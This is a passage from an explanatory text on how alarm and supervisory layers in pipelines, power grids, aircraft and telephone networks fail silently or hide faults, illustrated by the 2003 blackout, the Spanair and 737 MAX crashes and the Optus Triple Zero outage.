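The Board's staff visited 12 companies, interviewed 69 people and surveyed control centres. They found cluttered screens, poor contrast, too many colours and displays that colour-blind controllers would struggle to read. At one site, the alarm labels were codes that helped the SCADA manager diagnose the software but did little to help controllers understand the pipeline. Of 78 control centres, 26 had no plan for reviewing their alarms, and more than a quarter of the companies didn't rank alarms by priority.

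One company had a controller on watch only during business hours. When an alarm came in, the system alerted a receptionist or an answering service, who then called the controller on call. That controller relied entirely on the absence of calls to know that all was well, but a phone left off the hook would also have stopped calls from coming through.

Another company had a very good summary. It showed the volumes entering and leaving a section of pipeline on one display, and its controllers could identify leaks quickly. If 500 barrels an hour go in and 480 come out, the important figure is the difference of 20, which can't be seen from either number alone. A well-chosen difference makes the fault visible because it subtracts the normal flow, which a total does not do.

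Leak detection software makes this comparison continuously, correcting for factors such as pressure. The Board looked at 28 pipeline systems that had leaked more than 50,000 gallons, 16 of which had computer-based leak detection. The software detected the leak first in six of those 16. Outsiders detected it first in two of the 16, compared with five of the 12 systems without the software. This suggests that leak detection software helps, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

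Six out of 16 is poor, but it may understate how well the software works, because the count includes only leaks that grew past 50,000 gallons. A leak that the software caught early and the controller stopped at 5,000 gallons would not be counted. The 13 accidents have the same bias, because the Board investigates serious accidents and not the leaks that controllers handle well. Ten out of 13 therefore shows that SCADA problems are common in serious accidents, but not how often SCADA systems fail.

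Investigators can also count only what people record. Most of the controllers the Board interviewed had concerns about the length or rotation of their shifts, including lost sleep and tiredness at night. Yet the Board couldn't determine how much fatigue contributed to accidents, because the official accident form didn't cover work schedules.

The Gramercy company reviewed its alarms after the accident and cut those for leaks from between 150 and 200 a day to 60, or about 22,000 a year. If the company had ten real leaks a year and each set off one alarm, the predictive value would be about 1 in 2,200, so controllers would still have good reason to expect any given alarm to be false. The Board accepted the change as satisfactory. Its letter gives no figure for leaks that the new settings might miss, so it is unclear whether the company removed only false alarms.

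The Board recommended that the regulator require alarm reviews, better screens, training with simulated leaks and, on most lines, computer-based leak detection. Four years later, *Pipeline Safety* (2009), a rule from the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, set requirements for control rooms that use SCADA. Companies must now manage their alarms and, after an accident, check whether control room actions contributed to it.

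Long delays still occur. On 1 October 2021, controllers of a pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, received the first of a series of leak alarms from a line that an anchor strike had damaged earlier. According to the NTSB, the company spent 14 hours troubleshooting before the final shutdown, and 588 barrels of crude oil escaped. The accident shows that a supervisory layer can detect a fault and raise repeated alarms without operators responding promptly, though one accident doesn't prove that the rule failed.

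### How many alarms are too many?

Most plants that review their alarms compare them with one of two documents. The first is *Alarm Systems* (2024), a British guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) that engineers know as EEMUA 191. According to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), this fourth edition aligns the guide's terms with the latest standards and adds material on remote sites. The second is ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation in the United States.

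Earlier editions of EEMUA 191 rated an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 gives about one alarm in ten minutes as a target and about two as the most an operator can manage. Emerson, which sells control systems, publishes a table of typical targets and of the levels at which a plant should act:

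| Measure, for each operator | Target | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | 1–2 | over 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | under 5 | over 5 |

The first two rows give the same target, since two alarms every ten minutes make 288 a day. An operator has to keep up for a whole shift and usually has other work to do, which is a reason to set the target at one or two alarms in ten minutes, even though the students in the alarm-rate experiment described earlier coped with ten.

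An average alarm rate can also hide short periods with far more alarms. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If alarms arrived independently at an average of two in ten minutes, a period with more than ten would occur about once every two years. Real floods are far more common because one event sets off many alarms. The table's target of under 1% allows ten such periods a week, since a week has 1,008 ten-minute periods.

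At the Gramercy company, 150 to 200 leak alarms a day would have taken up between 52% and 69% of the daily target of 288 alarms if one controller had received all of them. The 60 a day that remained would take up 21%. These percentages don't include alarms from pumps, valves or communications.

Ships have a similar problem. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a report for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, drew on visits to 15 ships, the opinions of 65 watchkeepers and more than 12 years of alarm logs. In the foreword, Duncan Duffy of Lloyd's Register writes that the conclusions show the unintended consequences of combining many individual alarm requirements in one ship. Each requirement may be sensible, but if a ship has 600 alarms and each sounds only once every two days, the crew still gets 300 a day. Alarms probably add up in the same way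 in many plants.

The targets are useful for finding overloaded operators, but they measure only the number of alarms and how they are spread over time. A company can meet them by adding a second operator or by switching off alarms that it needs. A layer that produces no alarms because it has stopped working also meets every target in the table.

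## Accidents in which the supervisory layer stopped working unnoticed

A low alarm rate can mean that the alarm system has failed. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an electric utility in Ohio, froze, and the control room did not realise this for about an hour and a half. In that time the company lost three major transmission lines. Soon after four o'clock, the outages spread into a blackout across an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people.

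### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). FirstEnergy's operators watched the grid through an energy management system, a group of computers that collected readings, displayed them and raised an alarm when, for example, a circuit breaker opened or a voltage passed its limit. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. Shortly afterwards, the alarm process stalled on an event it never finished handling, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them.

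Some remote terminals in substations stopped working between 14:20 and 14:25. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm process failed, and the system automatically moved the server's software to a backup. The alarm process was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed too at 14:54.

With both servers down, the operators' screens could take 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The control room's chart recorders kept feeding paper, but most of the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

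Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the primary server, and at 15:08 the start-up diagnostics showed that the machine and all its expected processes were running. The staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not check with the operators, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff first heard of the alarm problem at 15:42, when an operator told them that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

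Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing the 345-kilovolt lines that supplied the Cleveland area, and people outside the control room were phoning about it. The callers included staff at American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, and at the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability in the region.

| Time | Event on the grid | Load, as a share of the line's emergency rating | Calls to FirstEnergy |
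|---|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects automatically | under 55% | AEP at 14:32 and 15:19 |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line lost | 44% | None about this line |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line lost | 88% | Power plants from 15:35, MISO at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line lost | 93% | AEP at 15:45 |

### Why the operators believed the silence

Only the alarm function had failed completely. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid data and sending them to AEP and MISO, so both had accurate information about FirstEnergy's grid. FirstEnergy's operators had the same information on their own displays, but no particular reason to open them. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, concludes that the operators could have found the first lost line on those displays shortly after 15:05 if they had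 known that the alarms had failed.

FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, and dismissed what callers told them. When AEP called for the second time, at 15:19, it had a confirmed record from its own end of the Star–South Canton line. The FirstEnergy operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. His alarm system had failed, but his answer led AEP to decide a minute later to treat the record from its own working equipment as a "fluke".

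The operator's reasoning was understandable, but it gave too much weight to the absence of alarms. Suppose that 99 of every 100 calls reporting a line trip are correct, and that a working alarm system catches 99% of real trips. Out of 100 calls, one will be wrong and about one will concern a real trip that raised no alarm. So when a call comes in without an alarm, the caller is about as likely to be right as wrong, and more likely to be right once we allow for the chance that the whole alarm system has failed. When the call concerns a major line, that is a good reason to test the alarm system.

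The silence was also suspicious. NERC notes that on a typical day the alarm printer would have produced scores of routine alarms over the same 90 minutes. If "scores" means only 40, and alarms arrive at random, the chance of 15 minutes without one is about 1 in 800. Real alarms come in bursts, so the true chance is higher. Even so, a simple program that warned after a long silence would probably have detected the failure before the first of the three lines was lost. People are poor at noticing when something routine stops, and nobody at FirstEnergy had the job of watching for it.

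Several people had clues to the failure. One operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. A technician reported at 14:36 that a remote terminal was dead. The operators responsible for voltages and for transmission sat across the hall from each other, kept separate handwritten logs, and rarely shared such clues.

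### Liveness checks and end-to-end tests

The diagnostics at 15:08 checked only whether the alarm process was running, so it passed even though it wasn't producing any alarms. An end-to-end test, such as a simulated breaker opening, would have exposed the failure.

There are useful checks between these two. The table compares three of them, of which FirstEnergy's staff carried out only the first.

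| Check | Result at 15:08 | Failures it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the expected processes running? | Passed | A process that runs without doing its work |
| Has the alarm process finished handling a test event in the past minute? | Would have failed | A frozen data feed, a broken console |
| Does a simulated fault produce an alarm on the operator's console? | Would have failed | A dead sensor or data link, if the test signal enters after it; alarms that the test does not cover |

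Even the third check covers only part of the path unless the test starts at the sensor. Opening a real breaker would test more of the path, but it would also disconnect a real line. An operator who gets a test alarm every hour may also come to dismiss a real alarm as a test.

FirstEnergy's computer staff could have found the failure that afternoon with a simpler check, by telephoning the control room and asking whether any alarms had arrived since the restart. NERC concluded that full testing could have revealed the failure as early as 15:08, three minutes after the first line was lost and 24 minutes before the second.

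Testing after a repair helps only if someone knows a repair is needed. The computer staff did not respond until 14:54, 40 minutes after the alarms had stopped, and they were responding to the failed servers. If the alarm process had stalled without bringing down the servers, they would not have been paged. The second server did not help because it was meant to replace broken hardware, and the fault was in the software that moved across to it. As the test-interval calculation showed, more frequent testing does little about failures that the test cannot detect.

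### The other causes of the blackout

The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. The task force put the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its system's weaknesses, its operators' lack of awareness that afternoon, its failure to trim trees, and inadequate support from the regional coordinators. All three lines were carrying less than their emergency ratings when they short-circuited against trees that had grown too tall. NERC judged that losing those three lines within about half an hour would have been extremely unlikely in calm weather with properly cleared land.

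MISO was supposed to provide a second layer of supervision, but that layer was impaired at the same time as the first, for a different reason. MISO's state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements, lacked current information about a line elsewhere in Ohio and produced no usable solution until 15:41. Without a solution, it could not calculate the effect of losing one more line.

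Investigators used a computer model of the grid to partly test whether working alarms would have prevented the blackout. Cutting 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, because a tree had already made its loss more likely. But it would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. The loss of that line at 16:05:57 caused the blackout to spread beyond northeastern Ohio, and existing protection could hardly have stopped the spread.

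Working alarms would thus have given the operators an hour between the first lost line and the point of no return. The model shows that prompt action would have worked, but these operators might not have taken it. They would have had to deliberately black out many customers, and they had no simulator training in emergencies and few breakers that could disconnect customers remotely.

### Take-off warnings that did not sound

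Silent failures also occur in much smaller supervisory layers. Airliners need flaps and slats, movable panels on the wings, to produce enough lift at take-off speed. On the MD-80 family of jets, a take-off warning system checks the flaps, slats and several other settings when the pilots push the throttles forward on the ground. If a setting is wrong, a horn sounds and a synthetic voice names the problem. The pilots hear nothing if the settings are correct, or if the warning system itself has failed.

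On 20 August 2008, the crew of Spanair flight 5022 took off from Madrid without extending the flaps and slats, and no warning sounded. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board, according to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the official findings.

CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), the Spanish investigators' report, explains that the take-off warning depended on a single relay, R2-5, an electrical switch that signalled to four systems whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. Current held the relay in the ground position. If it lost power, a spring returned it to the flight position, which turned off the take-off warning even if the aircraft was still on the runway.

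The relay also controlled the heater in an outside-air temperature probe. This heater should be off on the ground. Before the accident, the crew noticed an abnormally high reading from the probe and taxied back for repairs. Technicians disconnected the heater by opening its circuit breaker, and the aircraft left again.

Investigators later reproduced these conditions on a similar aircraft. With the relay disconnected, the temperature reading rose and the take-off warning did not sound. When they also opened the heater's breaker, the reading no longer rose, and the warning still did not sound. Nothing in the cockpit showed the condition of the relay or the warning system in either case. If the relay was at fault in Madrid, the technicians had removed the only visible symptom of the failure.

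The technicians had some reason to suspect the relay. Boeing knew of 103 cases between 2000 and 2008 in which the probe gave an abnormal reading on the ground, and airlines had solved 71 of them by replacing the R2-5 relay. But European rules did not require technicians to find the origin of a fault before releasing an aircraft with an item that was permitted to be out of use. The relay's role in the accident is also uncertain. The investigators had it examined three times, but according to the official findings quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, the reason for the warning's failure "could not be reliably established".

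A faulty relay could also have contributed to the crew's mistake. The return for repairs interrupted their preparations, and people tend to skip steps in a procedure after an interruption. The same fault would then have made the error more likely and disabled the warning against it. Calculations that treat the two failures as independent would badly underestimate the risk of both happening together.

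A similar accident had happened 21 years earlier. On 16 August 1987, Northwest flight 255, an aircraft of the same type, took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist and listed the lack of electrical power to the warning system as a contributing factor. It traced the loss of power to one circuit breaker but couldn't determine how it had happened. Douglas, the manufacturer, later suggested that the pilots might have shut the system off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the company argued that the same pilots might have deliberately disconnected a similar alarm on another MD-80 two days earlier.

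The warning unit in Detroit had a fail light that came on when the unit's self-monitor detected an internal failure. A latch then kept the light on, but the NTSB found the latch unset in the nearly undamaged unit. A unit without power can't run a self-test or light a lamp. In *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), the NTSB recommended changes to make an existing fail light on the overhead panel come on when the unit lost power.

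Pilots can test a take-off warning end to end by pushing the throttles forward while the aircraft is not ready for take-off and listening for the horn, but the timing of the test matters. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) recounts that a pilot who rode in the cockpit of the same Northwest aircraft on an earlier flight that morning reported hearing its warning call out "flaps". A test at the start of the day would therefore probably have found nothing wrong.

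After the Detroit accident, Douglas advised airlines to test the warning before every flight. Spanair required the test only before the first flight of the day or whenever the captain thought it necessary.

Three of five other European airlines that CIAIAC studied tested it before every flight. Europe's aviation safety agency made this compulsory in October 2008, two months after the accident.

In July 2009, the crew of another aircraft in the MD-80 family saw a high temperature reading while taxiing in Palma de Mallorca, remembered the accident, ran the new test of the take-off warning and found that the warning did not work. They confirmed that the flaps and slats were set correctly and flew to Barcelona, where technicians tested the warning again and found nothing wrong. The technicians replaced the relay anyway, and the high readings stopped. A system with an intermittent fault can pass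 even an end-to-end test, and a US government team had pointed out after the Detroit accident that no test protects against a later failure.

### A monitor on the alarm processor

Because tests leave gaps, operators also need something that monitors the alarm system continuously, which is a practical answer to Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarms stop working. The task force noted that engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's didn't do this. In 2003, the industry's operating policies had no detailed requirements for testing critical control room systems.

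NERC's standard TOP-010-1(i) requires companies that operate transmission grids, and those that balance supply and demand, to have an alarm process monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm processor fails. A companion standard, IRO-018-1(i), requires the same of regional coordinators such as MISO. Both took effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout, and were still in force in 2025.

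A common design uses a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm processor sends every few seconds. A separate device, the watchdog, warns operators when the signal stops. If one part of the software sends the heartbeat while another handles the alarms, the heartbeat can continue through a stall like FirstEnergy's. A safer design sends the heartbeat only after the alarm process has handled a test event. The watchdog should also have its own computer and power supply, or it may stop working along with the system it monitors, as the self-monitor did in Detroit.

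Even a good monitor on the processor will show no fault during several kinds of failure. The processor may be working correctly on readings that stopped updating an hour ago. An engineer may have entered the wrong limit for a voltage, or an operator may have suppressed an alarm and forgotten it. An alarm may leave the processor but never reach the console. Other safeguards, such as checks on the age and quality of incoming data, can catch some of these failures.

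The notification also has to reach someone who will act on it. FirstEnergy's servers automatically paged the computer staff, but the operators learned nothing from those pages. The NERC requirement is better here because it names the operators as the people to notify. They can then check the displays by hand and take a neighbour's telephone call more seriously.

### Silent failures that nobody investigates

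Investigators study a silent failure when it coincides with a fault and somebody gets hurt or loses power. Most silent failures probably don't coincide with a fault or cause such harm. Suppose an alarm system stops for 90 minutes at a random time, at a plant that has ten faults a year. The chance that a fault begins during that time is about 1 in 580. Otherwise, unless something else reveals the failure, the alarms come back after a restart and the shift ends normally.

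Aviation records include some of these uneventful cases. Boeing knew of 19 occasions between 2000 and 2008 on which the take-off warning failed a test, six of them together with a high temperature reading. Over the same period, CIAIAC lists two take-offs by MD-80-family aircraft with the warning not working and the flaps and slats retracted. One was the Madrid accident, and the other was in Lanzarote in 2007, where the aircraft rolled violently from side to side but landed safely. A tripped breaker had disabled the warning in Lanzarote. CIAIAC reports that the crew had trouble spotting the breaker because its white marking had turned grey with use.

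The real number of harmless failures must be higher than 19. Airlines did not necessarily report every failed test to Boeing, and an airline that tested once a day could miss a relay that stuck in the afternoon and worked again the next morning. Counting accidents therefore greatly underestimates how often warning systems fail silently. It also exaggerates how dangerous a single failure is, because crews usually extend the flaps anyway.

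The same bias affects what can be learned about operators from accidents. At FirstEnergy, trained operators missed the clues in the flat chart lines and telephone calls for an hour and a half, though in hindsight it seems that anyone should have recognised them. If operators elsewhere notice a frozen chart within five minutes and call the computer staff, no task force writes a report about it, so the accidents can't show how often people catch such clues.

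FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm software had also failed on occasions before 14 August, though not in the same way. A company that recorded every such failure, including how long it lasted and who noticed it, could estimate how often its alarm software fails silently.

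## Accidents in which the design hid the fault or attention was elsewhere

In four well-known accidents, a fault got past a filtering layer that was running as programmed. Investigators had to decide whether the cause was a design oversight or the operator's inattention, and in most of the cases both contributed.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia, a contractor to the Australian telephone company Optus, prepared to upgrade a firewall at an exchange in South Australia. They did not divert traffic from a call gateway before locking it. The network soon rerouted ordinary calls, but not most calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number. Over about 14 hours, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Optus eventually linked the outage to two deaths,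 and The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that coroners are still investigating.

Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an experienced executive. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished an account of her findings from the newsletter CommsDay. The first alert came within minutes of the work starting, and Nokia's staff put it down to the upgrade. A second followed about half an hour later. Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was the cause, but nobody investigated further. The engineers' checks after the work showed a rising rate of failed calls, but the engineers missed that too.

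Optus had at first given a different account. On 20 September it sent the government a draft statement, which the Department of Infrastructure later released under freedom of information law. The draft said that national call volumes had shown nothing unusual and that Optus had no alarm to warn it that some emergency calls were failing. In November, chief executive Stephen Rue told a Senate committee that staff had not acted on alarms.

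Both accounts could be true if the alerts were about failed calls in general and no alarm was specific to emergency calls. But in Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage*, Rue says engineers "misinterpreted" alerts suggesting that some Triple Zero calls were not going through. If he is right, the layer did give a usable warning, and the draft, written two days after the outage, was wrong.

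### Why the call figures looked normal

Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which can hide a severe local failure, as the earlier example of regional telephone traffic showed. Telstra, which answers all Triple Zero calls and passes them to the emergency services, had the same difficulty. It told the Senate inquiry that it answers about 32,000 calls a day, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. That is about 18,700 in an average 14 hours, so the 455 missing calls were roughly 2.4% of the total. Telstra's dashboards showed nothing unusual, and the company learned how serious the outage was only from Optus's televised press conference.

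Telstra could in theory have noticed an increase in calls rather than a drop. A phone that can't reach its own network is supposed to place an emergency call through any other network in range, which is called camping on. Only 66 calls got through this way, too few to stand out. Another 84 went through by a different path within Optus.

The share of emergency calls that failed would have been a much better figure to watch than the number. Suppose that 5% of emergency calls through a gateway normally fail, and that the layer checks each successive group of ten and sounds an alarm when at least five fail. If calls fail independently, the alarm sounds falsely two or three times a year. During an outage that blocks 75% of calls, it has a 98% chance of sounding after the first full group. At the average rate on 18 September, ten calls arrived in about 14 minutes. They would have taken longer at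 night, and repeated calls from the same person do not fail independently, but even an alarm after two hours would have shortened the outage by 12 hours.

Optus's initial testing after the work also missed the fault. According to the company's draft statement, the tests showed normal calls connecting. That was correct, but emergency calls behaved differently. A single test call to Triple Zero from a phone in the affected area would probably have revealed the fault.

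Five customers told Optus's call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero, but the staff escalated none of the reports. According to Schott, the staff followed a script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger. Optus also said on 21 September that nothing had alerted the call centre to a live problem, because the company had not detected the failures in its network. FirstEnergy's operators had made a similar mistake with their callers in 2003.

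Optus tested Triple Zero calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 pm, and service returned within minutes.

### The 737 MAX sensor alert

Optus had no alarm designed for the fault that occurred. Boeing had designed an alarm for the fault that occurred on the 737 MAX, but it could not work on most of the aircraft.

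The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on either side of the nose that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the pilots' displays should show the message "AOA DISAGREE". Boeing intended this message to be standard, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with a separate indicator of the angle itself, which airlines had to buy as an option. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that this fault affected about 80% of the fleet.

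Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that its engineers had discovered the problem in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries. Company experts decided that it did not affect safety and could wait for the next planned update of the display software. Boeing informed the FAA only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. By the time of the crash, Boeing had known about the defect, originally a design oversight, for more than a year.

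The Lion Air aircraft had a miscalibrated left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. In response, a flight control program called MCAS, which used only one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots' displays showed that the two airspeed readings disagreed, as did the two altitude readings, both because of the bad sensor. The aircraft's computers had both sensors' readings and could have displayed the cause too. Meanwhile, the pilots were struggling to keep the nose up and working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

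In their 2019 final report, Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors, mainly because a working alert could have helped technicians identify the bad sensor. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor the evening before the accident and landed safely. They reported the symptoms they had seen, and technicians worked on the systems those symptoms pointed to.

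The alert would probably have helped the pilots less once they were in the air. Its checklist listed airspeed and altitude errors as possible consequences but included no steps for stopping MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing reviewed the missing alert again in December 2018 and still found no safety problem, and the FAA rated the issue as low risk. Boeing and the FAA mainly considered whether pilots need the alert to fly safely. The KNKT also considered what technicians could learn from it after landing, which matters for any layer whose records guide repairs.

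### Eastern Air Lines flight 401

On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 lowered the landing gear on approach to Miami, and the green light for the nose gear did not come on. The gear was down, but both bulbs in the light had burned out. The captain levelled off at 2,000 feet with the autopilot on, and the crew tried to find out what was wrong. Somebody, probably the captain as he turned in his seat, then pushed the control column just hard enough to switch off the autopilot's altitude hold. The aircraft descended so gently that nobody felt it, and it crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

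The altimeters showed the descent throughout. When the aircraft had lost 250 feet, a half-second chime sounded at the flight engineer's station, but the engineer had gone below the cockpit to look at the landing gear. The cockpit recorder picked up the chime, but nobody on the recording mentions it. The first officer did not remark that something had happened to the altitude until the last few seconds before the aircraft hit the ground, about a minute and a half after the chime.

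The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, because they were preoccupied with the landing-gear light. It also found that the captain had not made sure that one pilot was watching the aircraft's progress at all times. Four people were available, including a maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit, so one could have watched the altimeter while the others dealt with the light. The multi-task experiments described earlier suggest that when nobody is assigned to monitor, people tend to focus on the visible and interesting task.

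The design made the descent easier to miss. The amber light for altitude deviations on Eastern's aircraft did not work below 2,500 feet, so a short chime was the only alert. The NTSB also found that the two autopilot computers needed different amounts of force on the column to release altitude hold. The first officer's panel could therefore still have shown that the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet when it wasn't.

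An air traffic controller also had a chance to catch the error in time. His radar showed the aircraft at 900 feet, and he asked the crew how things were coming along. They answered that they wanted to turn back towards the airport, and neither side mentioned altitude. The controller knew that the radar sometimes briefly showed wrong altitudes, so he had a reason to doubt the reading.

### The Tempe crash

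On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation made a mistake. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact.

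The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

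If the operator had depended on alerts alone, this would plainly be a design oversight. An alert at 1.2 seconds would have been better, but somebody looking at a phone would have had barely enough time to look up, understand the scene and brake. Unlike an operator in a control room, she could see the process itself through the windscreen, and watching it was her job. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

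It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing one. In 2017, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It prohibited phone use and had a camera facing the operator. The recordings could have revealed when an operator was inattentive, but supervisors seldom reviewed them.

The NTSB also criticised Uber for lacking an adequate way to deal with complacency. Because supervisors rarely checked, Uber could not have known whether many other operators also looked at their phones.

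### Blaming people or the design

Optus CEO Stephen Rue took the most extreme position on the Optus outage, telling the Senate committee that it was "totally personnel failure" and neither a design failure nor a control failure. Richardson reports in *‘Unbelievable’: Senator slams Optus CEO Stephen Rue as he blames staff* that Senator Sarah Henderson objected that Optus had not itself detected the outage and had not tested Triple Zero calls during the upgrade.

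Schott's findings don't support Rue's claim either. She listed ten mistakes by Optus and its staff, and wrote that only a lack of care and of disciplined adherence to procedure could explain them. But the tenth mistake was that Optus monitored emergency calls at the national level, so it could not see a regional failure. An engineer on duty that night could not have corrected this by being more careful.

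*Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a post on the software engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, disputes Schott's explanation, arguing that she judged the engineers without finding out how they normally work. For example, the seventh mistake on her list is that an engineer carried out the wrong procedure, but colleagues had selected that procedure and three reviewers had approved it. An earlier decision to isolate the firewall, which made it necessary to divert traffic, was an attempt to be cautious. The previous six upgrades of this kind had not involved isolation. Schott's report also does not explain the choice of an old procedure from 2022.

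The blog's claim that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process is too strong, since by Optus's own account, required engineers missed a planning meeting. But several people made the same mistake, which suggests a shared cause. If each of the three reviewers independently had a 90% chance of spotting the missing step, all three would miss it only once in a thousand times. If each of the five call-centre conversations independently had an even chance of leading to escalation, the chance that none did would be 3%. The shared cause at the call centre seems to have been the script. Among the reviewers, it may have been the form of the document, an assumption that somebody else had checked it, or what Schott called "a culture of … carelessness". Her evidence does not settle which, so it does not show whether replacing the staff could help.

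The consequences for individuals have been serious. In December 2025, Optus's chairman promised financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases", according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. In Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB blamed the company as well as the operator, but its finding of probable cause was about safety and had no legal force. A court deciding one person's guilt has little reason to apportion the rest of the responsibility.

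In July 2026, Australia's regulator, ACMA, began Federal Court proceedings against Optus Mobile over 1,005 alleged breaches of two obligations, to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is $250,000 per breach, or about $251 million in all. Optus has said only that it is reviewing the allegations (Optus, 2026). The case concerns whether the calls went through, so the court could decide it without ruling on how well Optus monitored them.

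The Senate committee's report, published in September 2026, blamed the system more broadly. The committee was "particularly alarmed" by Schott's evidence of carelessness and weak risk management at Optus, but it also criticised the regulator and the reliance on private companies. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* lists eight service failures that the committee examined between 2018 and July 2026. A committee studying eight failures at several companies is more likely to look for causes in the system than a reviewer hired to study one night, who will find more of them in that night's decisions.

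### Hindsight

People who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how obvious the warnings were. Schott found it astounding that staff attributed the alerts to the upgrade. Surfing Complexity objects that engineers expect alerts when they take equipment out of service, and that to judge the staff's decision fairly we would need to know how many similar alerts during the earlier upgrades had been harmless. It adds that Schott's report does not make clear how ambiguous the signals were.

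Even if nearly all such alerts were harmless, dismissing these without a check was a poor decision. If only one alert in 100 during an upgrade indicates a real fault, an engineer who assumes the alert is harmless will be right 99% of the time, so the assumption is reasonable. By Greenstein and Rouse's comparison of harms, however, a test call is still worthwhile if missing a real fault would do more than about 99 times as much harm as making the call. An outage of the emergency number easily meets that condition. A procedure that required the test would have spared the engineers the judgement.

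Hindsight distorts the other cases differently. A half-second chime seems important on the recording from flight 401 because the listener knows that the aircraft is descending. The crew, if they heard it, were trying to solve another problem. Hindsight matters less in Tempe, because Uber's rules prohibited phones before the crash and anybody could have predicted that a driver watching a programme might miss a pedestrian. Boeing's second review is unusual because the company knew about a crash by then and still reached the same conclusion about its alert as it had before.

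### What the inquiries and companies changed

After each accident, somebody proposed or made changes to both the machine and the way people worked.

| Case | Changes to the layer or the automation | Changes to people's work |
|---|---|---|
| Optus | Optus began monitoring Triple Zero volumes and failure rates state by state | Optus made escalation of customers' reports compulsory, and a new law penalises companies that don't test Triple Zero during upgrades |
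| 737 MAX | The FAA required software that makes the alert work on every aircraft and compares both sensors before MCAS acts | The FAA required revised checklists and simulator training |
| Eastern 401 | The NTSB recommended a warning light for altitude deviations that also works below 2,500 feet | The NTSB asked for procedures by which controllers could help crews whose altitude looked wrong |
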